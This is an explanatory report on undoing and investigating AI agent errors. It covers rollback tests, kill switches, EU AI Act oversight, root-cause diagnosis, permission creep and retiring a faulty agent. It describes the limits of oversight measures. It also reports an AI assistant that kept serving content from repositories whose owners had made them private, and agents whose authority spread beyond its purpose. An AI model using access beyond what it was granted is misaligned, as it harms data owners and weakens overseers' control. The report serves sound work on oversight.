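Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files. In all eight cases where someone else had changed the file after the agent, restoring the whole snapshot erased that person's work. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the two had changed different paragraphs. In the other four, both had edited the same line, and the merging software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

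These were artificial tests, and no two people edited a file at exactly the same moment. Undoing changes is harder when several agents work at once. If a second agent delays an order for new lamps because the stock count is mistakenly high, correcting the count won't place the delayed order.

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command isn't enough reason to let an agent act alone. The deployer also needs the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested recovery method, and protection for later work. It must also know that the action has no irreversible effects outside the system.

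### Do kill switches and rollback suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these tools will work well for agents. A kill switch shuts a system down after events that someone has to specify in advance, but agents often work in situations nobody anticipated. Rollback requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. They therefore criticise Article 14 of the EU AI Act for assuming that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt the system or reverse its actions. They add that the Act makes providers design or specify oversight measures but does not clearly require deployers to implement them.

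The objection to kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones. A person can press a stop button for a reason nobody wrote down. Some automatic triggers also work without anyone foreseeing the cause. A daily cap on refunds, for example, stops any fault that makes the agent spend too much. The more serious difficulty is noticing that something is wrong. The lamp fault costs only about $95 a day, so it might never reach the cap, and nobody would press the button until an audit found the problem.

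Gardhouse and colleagues are right that no rollback can retrieve a sent email or give a stranger back their place in a queue. But a safe state doesn't have to cover everything an agent touches. The shop can define one for its order records and unsent payments, and test whether it can restore them to that state. When a serious action has no safe state to return to, the shop has to rely on preventing mistakes, through narrower permissions or approval beforehand.

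### After the incident

Once the shop has repaired what it can, it should find out why the agent refunded the lamp. Ezell and colleagues suggest looking for causes in the system's design, its circumstances and the agent's reasoning. The update may have stopped giving the agent a separate price for each item. The order database may have limited how many requests it answered, so the agent sometimes saw only the total. Or the agent may have had the right prices and misread the complaint.

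These explanations require different repairs. The supplier would have to correct the update, the shop could raise the database's limit, and a misreading might require clearer instructions or a better model. More than one explanation may be true. An investigator can test them by giving the old and new versions the same recorded inputs, if the shop has kept them.

It is easy to blame the wrong step or agent for a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compared where the error began with the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. In 37 of the 88 runs where this comparison was possible, the error began earlier. The study also found that a model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs in one dataset. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In the dataset, 21 of these 25 failures were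 labelled as the fault of an agent other than the coordinator.

Software can help investigators find an agent's mistakes. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that AgentRx, a tool that keeps an auditable log of its diagnosis, located failures with accuracy 23.6 percentage points higher than existing methods that prompt a language model. It also improved root-cause identification by 22.9%. Microsoft was testing its own tool, and investigators should still check the diagnosis against the log.

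The review should also cover the agent's permissions. Wang and colleagues found that in 44 of their 695 incidents, access or authority granted for one purpose had spread to others. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, kept returning saved content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. The agent's permissions should lapse unless the shop's owner deliberately renews them. Nobody would have bought the missing lamp if the agent had lacked permission to mark items as returned.

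The owner must then decide whether to restore, restrict or retire the agent. Restoring its full powers makes sense once the shop has found and fixed the cause and retested the agent on similar cases. Until then, the shop should restrict it, but no more than necessary. If 200 of the 700 small refunds involve orders with several items, having clerks check all 200 would take over three hours a day and cost about $100, slightly more than the fault costs. Checking only the 40 that cover a whole order would cost about $20.

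Retiring the agent is the better choice if new kinds of mistake keep appearing, or if finding and repairing them costs more than the agent saves. The shop should then revoke all the agent's credentials and cancel its scheduled jobs. It should keep the logs, because customers may dispute the agent's refunds months later.
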